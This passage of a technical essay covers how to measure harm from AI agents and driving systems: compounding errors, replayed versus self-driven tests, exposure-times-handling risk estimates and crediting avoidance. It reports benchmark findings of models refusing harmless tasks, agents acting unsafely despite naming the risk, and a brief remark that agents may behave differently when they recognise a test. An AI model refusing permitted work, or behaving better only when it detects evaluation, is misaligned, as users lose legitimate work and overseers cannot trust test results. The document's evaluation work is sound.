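Even when the assumptions hold, the averaged parts do not predict the effect of a particular change. Suppose a company using Claude Fable 5.1 installs a filter that cuts its exposure to authority messages from 96% to 50%. With the 9% rate of accidental violations, the filter would reduce harm by 0.46 × (0.37 − 0.09), or 12.9 points, rather than the 11.5 in the corrected split, because the calculation uses Fable's own failure rate instead of the two models' average. Training that lowered Fable's failure rate to Qwen's 31% would reduce harm by 5.8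 points, rather than 4.4. Doing both would reduce it by 15.9 points, less than the sum of 18.6, because the filter would remove some of the messages that the training had taught the model to refuse.

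## Estimating total risk from whole runs and staged tests

BACKDROP's testers planted every hazard, so its rates are good for comparing models but do not measure how much harm a model would do in ordinary work. To estimate that, testers have to let the agent work normally, because its choices determine which situations it faces. Some of these situations arise only from the agent's mistakes, and a test built from somebody else's work will not contain them.

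### How small errors add up

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying recordings of an expert, gives the clearest mathematical account of this problem. Developers can test such a program on situations from the recordings by counting how often its action differs from the expert's. But as Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, the program's actions affect which situations it meets later. After one mistake, it may face a situation that the expert never did and that it wasn't trained on, which makes another mistake more likely.

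Let ε be the chance of a mistake per step in the expert's situations, and let a run have T steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an intuition for a bad case, in which the program never gets back on track. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and all the remaining T − t + 1 steps then go wrong. Adding this up over every possible t gives

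expected bad steps = Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1) ≈ ½εT² when εT is small

With a mistake rate of 0.1%, the results are:

| Steps in the run | Bad steps if the program recovers at once | Bad steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 |

Doubling the length of the run doubles the harm when the program recovers and nearly quadruples it when the program does not.

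Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general limit. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

program's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

In some tasks the extra cost really does grow with the square of T. The limit is much better if testers measure ε in the situations that the program itself reaches:

program's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε

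Here u is the most that a single mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over right after it. For a run of 200 steps and a mistake rate of 0.1%, the extra cost is guaranteed to be at most 40 if the rate is measured in the expert's situations, and at most 0.6 if it is measured in the program's own situations and u is 3. When a mistake cannot be undone, u can be as large as T, and measuring in the program's own situations then gives no better guarantee.

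Ross and colleagues also turned this into a training method, DAgger. The program acts, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the developers retrain the program on all the examples labeled so far.

Growth with the square of the run's length is a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a different training objective, the logarithmic loss, can reduce it to linear growth when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. If the total reward at stake does not grow with the run, the length may not matter. But Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, like steering angles. Their result covers simple, smooth programs, and they describe ways around it, such as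 carrying out several planned actions at a time. The theory therefore does not predict how much worse a particular agent will do in its own situations, so evaluators have to measure it.

### Replayed and self-driven tests

Developers of driving software use both kinds of test. In a replayed (open-loop) test, the software plans the next few seconds from a moment in a recorded drive, but its plan doesn't affect what it is shown next. In a self-driven (closed-loop) test, a simulator carries out the plan and shows the software the view from the car's new position.

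*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares how models handle turns at junctions when they plan on replayed recordings and when they drive in a simulator. On NAVSIM, a widely used replayed benchmark, four models planned 86–95% of turns successfully. The same four passed only 9–68% of turns when they drove in three photorealistic simulators, even though the pass rule was more lenient. Not all of this drop comes from the switch to driving, because the turns were different and models did much better in simulators that their developers had used.

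A comparison within one model, garage, is cleaner. At each moment in a junction, Gao and colleagues checked whether the model's planned position two seconds ahead was inside a one-metre corridor around the human driver's path. The plan fell outside the corridor 2–3% of the time when garage started from the human driver's positions, and 12% of the time when it started from positions it had reached by itself. A test that replayed the human's drive would therefore have understated this model's error rate by a factor of four to six.

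The errors that ruined a turn were often small. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4° as it entered a junction, three models failed between 18% and 32% of the turns they otherwise passed, but only when the rotation was in one direction, specific to each model. They also took 71 failed turns and corrected each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than 2°. With this correction, 36 of the turns succeeded, compared with 3 when corrections of the same size were made in a random direction.

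On straight roads the models also drift, but they steer back. In one simulator, four models completed 33–56% of the turns but 87–91% of equally long straight stretches. This fits the theory, in which the harm from a mistake depends on whether the agent can recover.

Training the agent on situations it had encountered itself also helped. Gao and colleagues retrained a lane-keeping model first on recordings of human drivers, which raised its pass rate in one simulator from 19% to 51%, and then with DAgger, which raised it to 76%. Without the examples from the model's own driving, the pass rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower, depending on the simulator.

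Replayed tests can still be useful for ranking systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the published results of eight driving systems. A system's overall NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its score when it controlled the car in another simulator. For NAVSIM's collision measure alone, the correlation was only 0.45. SafeDrive, one of the eight, ranked first on all three of NAVSIM's safety measures but fifth when it controlled the car.

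The self-driven score also penalises slow driving, which Wang and colleagues think is why SafeDrive did badly, so the result does not show that SafeDrive crashes more than its rivals. The collision scores ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5, so they could not separate the systems well. A developer could reasonably use a replayed test to choose candidates for further testing, but could not estimate a rate of harm from it.

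### Harm summed over whole runs

MACHIAVELLI (Pan et al., 2023) was an early attempt to score language agents on whole runs. It consists of 134 text games in which every scene offers several actions, with labels for deception, theft, killing and other harms. The agent picks its own path through the story, and the benchmark adds up its violations over the playthrough, then scales the total so that a player who picks actions at random scores 100.

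Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, report these results for ten of the games:

| Player | Game points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained to score points | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained to score points, with a penalty for predicted harm | 27.7 | 106 |
| Language model (Llama 2 7B) | 12.8 | 104 |
| The same language model, with an instruction to act ethically | 12.4 | 97 |

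The agent trained only for points committed 62% more violations than the random player. Most of this extra harm was unnecessary, since the agent trained with a penalty committed nearly as few violations as the random player while earning only 7% fewer points than the agent trained only for points. The language model's scores near 100 are weak evidence of caution, because this small, older model earned hardly more points than the random player.

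These totals include the effect of the agent's path, which a test of isolated scenes would miss. But they don't show whether the points-trained agent chose storylines with more opportunities for harm or took more of the opportunities it had. Testers could use the labels to find out, by counting the scenes in which the agent had a harmful option and the share of those scenes in which it took one.

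*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts risks into everyday tasks instead of games. Its 750 tasks involve ordering food, getting help with in-store purchases and booking travel, and each contains a trap. In one delivery task, for example, false product information leads the agent to order food containing an allergen, even though the agent knows about the user's allergy. A language model read each whole run to decide whether the agent broke the relevant rule. Two people then checked each decision and corrected fewer than 5%.

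The traps worked in 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the agent. Zheng and colleagues also found that models that looked safe on AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly malicious requests, could still be vulnerable in ordinary tasks.

Although the agent chooses its own steps, Risky-Bench does not measure total risk. It checks each run only for the violation the trap was meant to cause, so it misses any other harm. Every task contains a trap, so the 25–60% is not a rate for ordinary orders. The traps also differ in how easily an agent can avoid them. An altered system prompt reaches the agent in every run, but the agent sees a doctored product description only if it looks at the product. In the delivery tasks, traps in the environment, such as these descriptions, worked 11.1% of the time on average. Some may have failed because the agent never opened the description.

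To turn such a figure into a risk estimate, an evaluator needs to know how often the trap occurs in practice. If one order in 1,000 involved such a trap, an 11.1% success rate would mean about 11 violations per 100,000 orders.

Planted hazards can also largely determine the score of a whole run. In the driving simulator HUGSIM, 81% of the scenarios contain added vehicles, some of which steer towards the car being tested. Gao and colleagues replayed the original human drives, which cannot react to the added vehicles. The replays scored 0.88 out of 1 without those vehicles and 0.15 with them. Failed turns had little effect on the overall score. Two models scored 0.46, although one passed 51% of the turns and the other 68%.

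### The two-part estimate

Testers can avoid planting hazards at an artificial rate by measuring exposure and handling separately. They count encounters in *natural runs*, in which they plant nothing and the agent makes every choice, and they measure the handling failure rate in staged encounters. For one kind of hazard,

failures per run = (encounters ÷ natural runs) × (failures ÷ staged encounters)

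Suppose an agent completes 10,000 natural runs and its logs show 12 encounters with a hazard. The testers then stage 60 encounters of the same kind, and the agent fails 3 times. The estimate is

12/10,000 × 3/60 = 0.0012 × 0.05 = 0.00006

or 6 failures per 100,000 runs. Both counts are small, so the estimate is imprecise. Its relative standard error, a measure of how far chance alone typically moves the result, is

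√(1/12 + 0.95/3) = √(0.083 + 0.317) ≈ 0.63

or 63%. A rough 95% range, which treats encounters as independent, is 2 to 21 failures per 100,000 runs.

If the testers had only watched the 10,000 natural runs for failures, they would have expected to see 0.6. They would have had a 55% chance of seeing none, in which case they could have concluded only that the rate was probably below 30 per 100,000. That limit is not much worse than the upper end of the two-part range, so at this scale the main benefit of the two-part method is a usable central estimate. To reach a standard error of 63% by direct observation, the testers would need about 42,000 runs.

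The two-part method gains more when the testers add staged encounters. This table assumes that the underlying rates stay the same:

| Natural runs | Staged encounters | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 60 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 600 | 34% |

Here, 540 more staged encounters reduce the error far more than 90,000 more natural runs. Direct observation would need about 145,000 runs to reduce the error to 34%. But staging can't reduce it below 29%, because the exposure figure still depends on 12 encounters.

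The same idea works with more than two parts. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test automated driving, describes *subset simulation*, which divides a rare failure into a series of more likely stages. Testers estimate how often the car gets from each stage to the next and multiply the results. Practitioners told the reviewers that they already use similar techniques, but that the techniques work less well when a scenario has many variables.

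Automated driving researchers have used versions of the two-part estimate for years. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calculates total risk this way, scenario by scenario. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates exposure by counting how often per hour combinations of events, such as a lane change in front of a slower vehicle, occur in driving data.

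In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) treat hazards as external to the car and estimate their frequency from recordings of human drivers, counting a hazard as present whenever the driver brakes at 2 m/s² or more. Putze and colleagues' objection to borrowed exposure figures applies here too. Natural runs avoid the problem because they record the agent's own encounters.

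### Whether staged encounters resemble natural ones

The two-part estimate is correct only if the agent fails as often in staged encounters as in the ones it gets into by itself. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the relevant quantity as the chance of failure in a scenario drawn at random from actual operation. Testers seldom choose scenarios that way, since they usually want difficult ones that expose faults.

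The estimate can be far too low for an agent that avoids easy hazards. Suppose 45 of the 60 staged encounters were easy, 15 were hard, and all 3 failures were in the hard ones. If the agent's 12 natural encounters were all hard, its handling failure rate in use is 3/15, or 20%, and the total risk is 24 failures per 100,000 runs, four times the original estimate. Testers can correct this by reweighting the staged results if they can measure difficulty the same way in staged and natural encounters, and if they have enough staged encounters of the kind the agent meets in use.

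Agents may also behave differently in a test. If a language-model agent recognises half the staged encounters as tests and never fails in those, all 3 failures come from the other 30. Its true failure rate is then 10%, and its total risk is 12 per 100,000 runs instead of 6.

Gao and colleagues found a large gap between staged and natural performance in driving. They pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained their model to steer back. In a staged test with similar pushes, the retrained model failed 4 of 27 turns (15%), compared with 13 (48%) for a control model that had trained equally long without the new data. But when the two models drove by themselves, the retrained one did no better in any of the three simulators, and in one of them its pass rate on turns was 17 percentage points lower. The retrained model had learned to rely more on the navigation route to correct its position,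 and in one simulator that route lies metres away from the lane at corners.

A two-part estimate based on those pushes would have shown a large improvement that did not exist. The gap may be larger than usual because the model had trained on the same kind of push that the test used, and the comparison uses only one control model. The result is still a good reason to keep the staged encounters used for measurement separate from those used for training.

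Testers can make staged encounters more realistic by starting them from natural ones. In a simulation, they can save the state of the world at each of the agent's 12 encounters and run the agent five times from each, which gives 60 trials. These trials give less information than 60 separate encounters would, because they contain only 12 different situations. The testers also have to restore everything that affects the agent's behaviour, which for a language-model agent includes all the text it has read so far. Gao and colleagues could not do this in two of their three simulators, where starting the car at the turn did not reliably give the same outcome as the full drive.

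Testers should also check how many of the 12 natural encounters ended in failure. If the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of 3 or more failures is only 2%, so seeing 3 or more would strongly suggest that the staged encounters were too easy. Seeing fewer than 3 would be much weaker evidence that the staged encounters were hard enough, because the chance of that is 56% even if the true rate is 20%.

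The whole runs and the staged tests must define an encounter in the same way. Suppose the testers count an encounter in the whole runs whenever a malicious email arrives, but begin each staged test with the email already open. If the agent opens one in ten of these emails, the estimate will be ten times too high.

Finally, the method covers only the hazards that testers thought to count. In about nine out of ten of the failed turns that Gao and colleagues studied, the car did not hit another vehicle. Most often, it left the road or hit something beside the road after making a small steering error. An evaluator who counted only encounters with other road users would have missed most of these failures, but anyone watching the whole drive would have seen them.

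## Which avoidance deserves credit

An agent can avoid harm by seeing a hazard coming and reaching the same result another way, as a careful driver does by slowing down before a blind corner. An evaluator would want to reward this. But harm rates alone don't distinguish this agent from one that does little harm because it is too incompetent to reach the hazard, refuses most requests, picks the easy jobs, or leaves the danger to somebody else.

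### Incompetence

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks with real tools, such as a browser and a command line. In many tasks, the danger comes after an ordinary step. For example, the agent has to download a file before anyone can persuade it to alter that file. Depending on the model, agents failed 35% to 49% of tasks before reaching the danger, usually because of trouble with web pages, logins or tools.

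The benchmark measures safety in two ways. A language model reads the run and counts unsafe attempts as well as successes, while a program checks only whether the damage is there at the end. Both published rates cover only the tasks in which the agent reached the danger, so the fourth row of this table is a new calculation:

| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that failed before the danger | 34.8% | 48.9% |
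| Unsafe behaviour after reaching it, including failed attempts | 52.6% | 62.8% |
| Unsafe result after reaching it | 52.2% | 32.8% |
| Unsafe result, as a share of all tasks | 34.0% | 16.8% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 40.4% | 20.9% |

Judged by results, DeepSeek-R1 did half as much damage as GPT-5, but it also completed half as many tasks and behaved unsafely more often once it reached the danger. Its unsafe behavior may have caused some harms that the program checking the results cannot detect, such as an abusive message, but incompetence probably explains much of the gap between that behavior and the damage measured.

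*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar effect the "Complexity Paradox". Its benchmark, OASIS, has 375 harmful tasks of three lengths, all of which the agent should refuse. Several models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest. Ma and colleagues explain that the long tasks exceeded the agents' ability to plan, and the resulting failures looked like refusals.

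Another of their results fits this explanation less well. When they told the agents which tool to use at each step, which removes most of the planning, all eight models refused more often. GPT-5, for instance, went from 78% to 91%. Naming the tools may have made the harmful purpose more obvious, so the two effects could be pulling in opposite directions. OpenAgentSafety gives better evidence for incompetence because it records whether each run reached the danger. (The weaker models in BACKDROP, which met fewer planted hazards, may be another case.)

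This kind of safety disappears as the agent improves. If DeepSeek-R1 reached the danger as often as GPT-5 and succeeded at everything unsafe it attempted, the share of all tasks with unsafe results would rise from 17% to 41%.

### Blanket refusal

OASIS also contains 60 harmless tasks. With the tools supplied, GPT-5-Mini and Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused similar shares of the harmful tasks (95% and 94%), but GPT-5-Mini also refused 35% of the harmless ones, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused none. With only 60 harmless tasks, Qwen's true refusal rate on them could be as high as 5%, still far below 35%.

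How often an agent refuses harmless tasks also depends on the set-up. GPT-5-Mini refused only 10% of them when it had to choose its own tools. Evaluators therefore need to measure these refusals under the conditions in which the agent will be used.

### Picking easy work

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were and also published figures for individual surgeons.

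Even after a surgeon's figures are adjusted for risk, he could improve them by turning away the sickest patients, because he knows things about them that the adjustment leaves out. An adjustment that was right on average would still leave some temptation to do this, because many surgeons' figures are based on few operations and a handful of unlucky deaths could ruin a reputation.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this happened. They used records from 1987 to 1994 of elderly patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme. They compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states so that nationwide trends would cancel out.

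The study compares bypass patients with heart-attack patients. Bypass surgery is usually planned, so surgeons can choose who gets it, but hospitals have to take nearly everyone who arrives with a heart attack. If publication had simply made surgeons better, heart-attack patients should have benefited too, since about one in six of them went on to have a bypass.

The researchers measured illness by each patient's hospital spending in the year before treatment. In the 2002 working paper, this spending fell by 7% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania between 1990 and 1994 and stayed level elsewhere. Among heart-attack patients, it rose by about 9% both in those two states and elsewhere. Surgeons in the two states were therefore operating on healthier people, although the people who might need surgery had not become healthier.

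| Outcome within a year | Estimated effect of publication | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Death, bypass patients | about −1 point | |
| Death, all heart-attack patients | +0.45 points | 33% |
| Heart failure, heart-attack patients already in hospital the year before | about +2.3 points | 9.4% |
| Another heart attack, same patients | about +0.5 points | 5.5% |

Deaths fell among the patients surgeons chose to operate on, but seem to have risen slightly among all heart-attack patients (an estimate that is only marginally significant). The clearest harm was to people who had been ill before their heart attack. They became less likely to have angioplasty, the main alternative to a bypass, and waited longer for treatment.

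The share of heart-attack patients who had bypass surgery rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, but all of the increase was among healthier patients. A hospital that tracked only its number of operations would have seen no sign that surgeons were avoiding sicker patients.

Dranove and colleagues conclude that publication did harm on balance, but they limit the claim to its first few years. They also found that more of the severely ill went to teaching hospitals, which was a benefit. When they allowed the two states their own long-term trend, the changes in treatment disappeared but the worse outcomes remained. That weakens the evidence that turning patients away caused the harm.

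Supporters of publication have evidence too. According to California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*, researchers at Duke University found that access to bypass surgery in New York had not declined and that outcomes were markedly better. Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall in deaths among bypass patients, but they attribute it to which patients were chosen for surgery. Medical Xpress' *Study finds public reporting of heart-bypass surgery outcomes in California* (2010) reports that bypass patients in California were just as ill in 2006 as in 2003, and that deaths in the highest-risk group had fallen by 26%. But publication began in 2003, so the comparison includes no earlier year that could show whether surgeons then began turning some patients away.

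Later reviews are moderately favourable to public reporting. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, say the measured effects are mostly positive but vary widely between studies. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, find modest improvements in some outcomes, along with avoidance of high-risk cases. Public reporting may well do more good than harm in many places, but a study that covers only people who had surgery cannot show what happened to those who did not.

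Dranove and colleagues suggest that states report on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had an operation. The equivalent for agents is to calculate harm and work done over every task users offered, including the ones the agent declined.

### Moving risk onto others

A driverless car that is unsure what to do can stop where it is. This lowers its own chance of a crash, but a fire engine behind it may be unable to pass. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, report that emergency services in San Francisco recorded at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a figure that later rose to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases injured a person, but they delayed crews and distracted them from emergencies. Most of the cases would not appear in a count of the cars' crashes.

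Koopman and Widen also point out that robotaxis could draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. Deaths could then rise even if the robotaxis drove as safely as people do.

A language-model agent could do the same by forwarding every suspicious attachment to a colleague. Forwarding is sometimes the right decision, though. Suppose the agent would mishandle 10% of 50 attachments and the colleague would mishandle 2%. Forwarding them all would prevent five failures and cause one. If the colleague is no more careful than the agent, forwarding improves the agent's record without making the company safer. The evaluator therefore has to count failures by whoever handles the attachments.

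### Harm against the share of tasks attempted

Researchers who study when a model should decline to answer have a standard way to expose refusal. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case, given the cost of an error and the cost of a rejection. The modern version uses two quantities:

coverage = tasks attempted ÷ tasks offered

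selective risk = failures ÷ tasks attempted

If the model gives a confidence score with each answer, testers can set a threshold and treat every answer that scores below it as declined. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes moving the threshold from 0 to 1 to produce a *risk-coverage curve*, which plots selective risk at each level of coverage. A smaller area under the curve means fewer errors for the same amount of work attempted.

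Some systems have one built-in level of caution, so they give only a single point on the risk-coverage curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares such a system with an adjustable one by tuning the adjustable one until both attempt the same share of tasks. Suppose agent E attempts 100 tasks and does harm in 10, while agent F attempts 60 and does harm in 3. F's selective risk is half of E's. The testers then make E decline the 40 tasks it is least sure about, and it does harm in 2 of the remaining 60. E is safer at the same coverage, so F's lower selective risk came from attempting fewer tasks.

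Counting correct answers as well as errors can show whether a system did more than skip the hard questions. *MuninAI* (2026) compares a language model on its own with the same model inside a system built for research groups. On one set of questions, the system reduced coverage from 84.4% to 62.8% and the error rate among the answers from 51.8% to 10.4%. For every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 44 to 7, while right answers rose from about 41 to 56. Skipping questions cannot add right answers, so the system must also have answered better.

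*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) measures the downside of declining more directly. It counts a refusal as "lost value" if a baseline method answered the same question correctly. In one comparison, the cautious method declined 12.3% of questions and reduced wrong answers by 4.2 percentage points. If both methods gave the same answers to the remaining questions, the baseline got about two thirds of the declined questions right.

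High coverage is not always good, because some of MuninAI's questions concern references that do not exist, and a model should decline to answer those. An evaluator should keep them separate from the questions a model ought to answer.

For agents, the curve can also fail to show incompetence. In question answering, a wrong answer counts as a failure, so incompetence raises the measured risk. But an agent that attempts every task, finishes none and damages nothing would have full coverage and zero harm.

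### Completion without violation

The simplest way to close that gap is to count only tasks that the agent finishes without breaking a rule. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, call this *Completion under Policy*:

Completion under Policy = tasks completed with no violation ÷ all tasks

Their benchmark has 375 tasks in business software, with 3,057 rules attached, such as asking the user before deleting a customer record. Three web agents built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed an average of 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. The agents therefore broke at least one rule in 38% of the tasks they completed.

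An agent that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that never finishes. But an evaluator who looks at the share of completions that were clean, instead of the score itself, will be misled:

| Agent | Completed | Completed without violation | Clean share of completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

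WebVoyager does best by that share but has the lowest score. Levy and colleagues say its gap is small because the agent seldom reaches the points where rules apply. This makes it another case of avoidance through incompetence.

The score gives zero both to a task that the agent declined and to one in which it deleted the customer database and then crashed. Two agents could both score 20% even if one did no harm in the tasks that scored zero and the other did a great deal. Levy and colleagues therefore also report how often agents broke each kind of rule, including in tasks they did not finish. An evaluator needs both figures and some measure of severity.

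### Whether a safe way existed

None of these measures separates needless refusals from necessary ones, which depends on whether the agent could have done the task safely. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around this condition. At a given moment, let F be the set of actions that would do what the user asked and S the set that would avoid the danger. If the two sets overlap, the agent can do the task safely and refusing is unnecessary. If they do not, the agent should step in, for instance by refusing, asking for confirmation or proposing something else.

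Suppose a user asks a smart-home agent to switch off devices. If the request leaves the choice of devices open, the agent can spare the refrigerator and the security camera. If the user insists on switching off everything, no action both obeys and is safe. Shang and colleagues rewrote scenarios in this way, changing as little as possible, and tested 20 models on 1,249 items:

| Models | Unsafe actions, safe way exists | Unsafe actions, no safe way |
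|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| Other general open-weight | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

Every model acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way to do the task. Frontier models rarely refused when a safe way existed, and when none did, they most often proposed an alternative. Open-weight models trained specifically for safety refused more often than other open-weight models, even when they could have done the task safely. The unsafe-action rate alone would not show this, because refusing is always safe.

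A panel of language models judged whether each action was safe, and its labels are imperfect. In a check of 84 cases, a similar panel agreed with people 79% of the time. The differences in the table are probably too large and too consistent for labeling errors to explain.

AURA-Eval starts every model at the same decision, so it cannot credit avoidance that happened earlier. That earlier behaviour may determine whether a safe option exists. For example, an agent that backed up files in the morning can delete them safely in the afternoon, but without the backup it may have only bad options left. The equivalent of this earlier avoidance in driving is conflict avoidance.

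### Naming a risk and acting on it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* that what an agent writes about a danger is an unreliable sign of genuine care. They took 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky and used each in three ways. First they described the action in general terms and asked the model whether it was risky. Then they showed the model the actual run and asked again. Finally they put the model into the run just before the risky action and let it continue.

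Models recognised more than 98% of the risks in general terms and 60% to 88% in the actual runs. When they had to act, they behaved safely in only 5% to 26% of cases. More capable models did not have a clearly smaller gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem. Every case was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100% on the first two tests. The cases also came from runs in which some agent had already acted badly, so they are harder than ordinary work. Most of the models date from 2024, and simply telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be careful raised its rate of safe action from 18% to 55%.

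AURA-Eval supports a more moderate conclusion with newer models. Frontier models generally acted more safely when they treated the danger as a concern in their reasoning. But Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, acted unsafely about half the time even after spelling out the consequences. An agent's comments can help explain why it avoided a hazard, but credit for avoiding it should depend on what the agent did.

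### The credit formula

A *reference policy* is the driver or agent whose behaviour serves as the yardstick for how much harm would otherwise have occurred. With one in place, the credit for avoidance is

credit = harm avoided − work lost − risk moved

where all three terms are differences from the reference policy on the same set of offered tasks.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a robotaxi fleet and a reference policy that accepts every trip, with an expected harm of 100 units. The fleet's own expected harm is only 8 units. But it declines trips worth 60 units, and because its cars stop in the road whenever they are unsure, it moves 20 units of risk onto other people. Its credit is

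(100 − 8) − 60 − 20 = 12

An evaluator who counted only the fleet's own harm would have credited the fleet with 92. The three terms must be in the same unit, so someone has to decide how much harm a completed trip is worth. If the declined trips were worth 20% more, the credit would be zero.

Behavior that only resembles good avoidance earns little or no credit under the formula. Incompetence and refusal both show up as lost work, so the evaluator needs the run logs to tell them apart. Picking easy work also shows up as lost work, unless tasks are valued only by how easy they are. In the case of the New York surgeons, the largest loss would be the worse health of untreated patients.

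The result depends heavily on the reference policy. Suppose all the trips on offer are worth 150 units, and that none of these reference policies moves any risk:

| Reference policy | Its harm | Work it declines | Fleet's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every trip | 100 | 0 | 92 − 60 − 20 = 12 |
| Drives carefully, declines a few trips | 40 | 10 | 32 − 50 − 20 = −38 |
| Never leaves the depot | 0 | 150 | −8 + 90 − 20 = 62 |

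The fleet is slightly better than the reckless service, much worse than the careful one and better than no service. A company that could choose its own baseline would have a reason to choose a reckless one. The most useful baseline is whatever would do the work if the agent did not, such as local taxi drivers or the employee who now sorts the email. Koopman and Widen warn that a comparable human baseline is hard to establish for driving.

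The choice of reference matters less for comparisons between agents. The fleet completes 90 units of work, does 8 units of harm and moves 20 units of risk, so its score is 90 − 8 − 20 = 62. Scored the same way, the reckless reference gets 50, the careful one 100 and the depot 0. The fleet's credit is its score minus the reference's score. If all agents share a reference, changing it shifts their credit by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

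### Total harm or a separate score

If changing the reference policy never changes how agents rank, an evaluator can do without one and rank them by work done minus all the harm they cause. This is a good argument for counting only total harm and work done. An agent that avoids hazards already scores higher because it causes less harm, so a bonus for avoidance would reward it twice. The bonus would also be easy to exploit. An email agent that earned points for each malicious message it declined to open could raise its score by searching the spam folder for more of them.

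The main reasons to measure avoidance separately are practical. Serious harm is rare, so a test of practical size may not produce enough of it to compare agents. Over 1,000 tasks, the invented agents A and B from the first comparison would each cause about one failure or none, which is too few to tell them apart, but the difference between their 50 and 4 encounters would be easy to detect. Total harm also doesn't show whether a low rate will last. DeepSeek-R1's low rate of unsafe results would probably rise if its skills improved, whereas a habit of using narrower tools might persist.

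These arguments support reporting avoidance next to the total, but not adding it to the total. A buyer choosing between two agents for a known job should compare their work done and total harm, including moved risk, if there is enough data to estimate them. Otherwise, exposure and handling failure rate together are the best substitute. A developer needs those two measures in either case to decide what to fix.

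Koopman and Widen object to judging safety by total harm alone. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, and expect that many people would reject it. They would define safety as meeting a set of limits, including one on total risk. Some of these limits could increase total harm. For example, they would require cars to stop fully at stop signs even if a study found that rolling through reduced crashes. An evaluator can combine the two approaches by first rejecting any agent that breaks a limit, such as one on delays to emergency vehicles, and then ranking the rest by work done and total harm.
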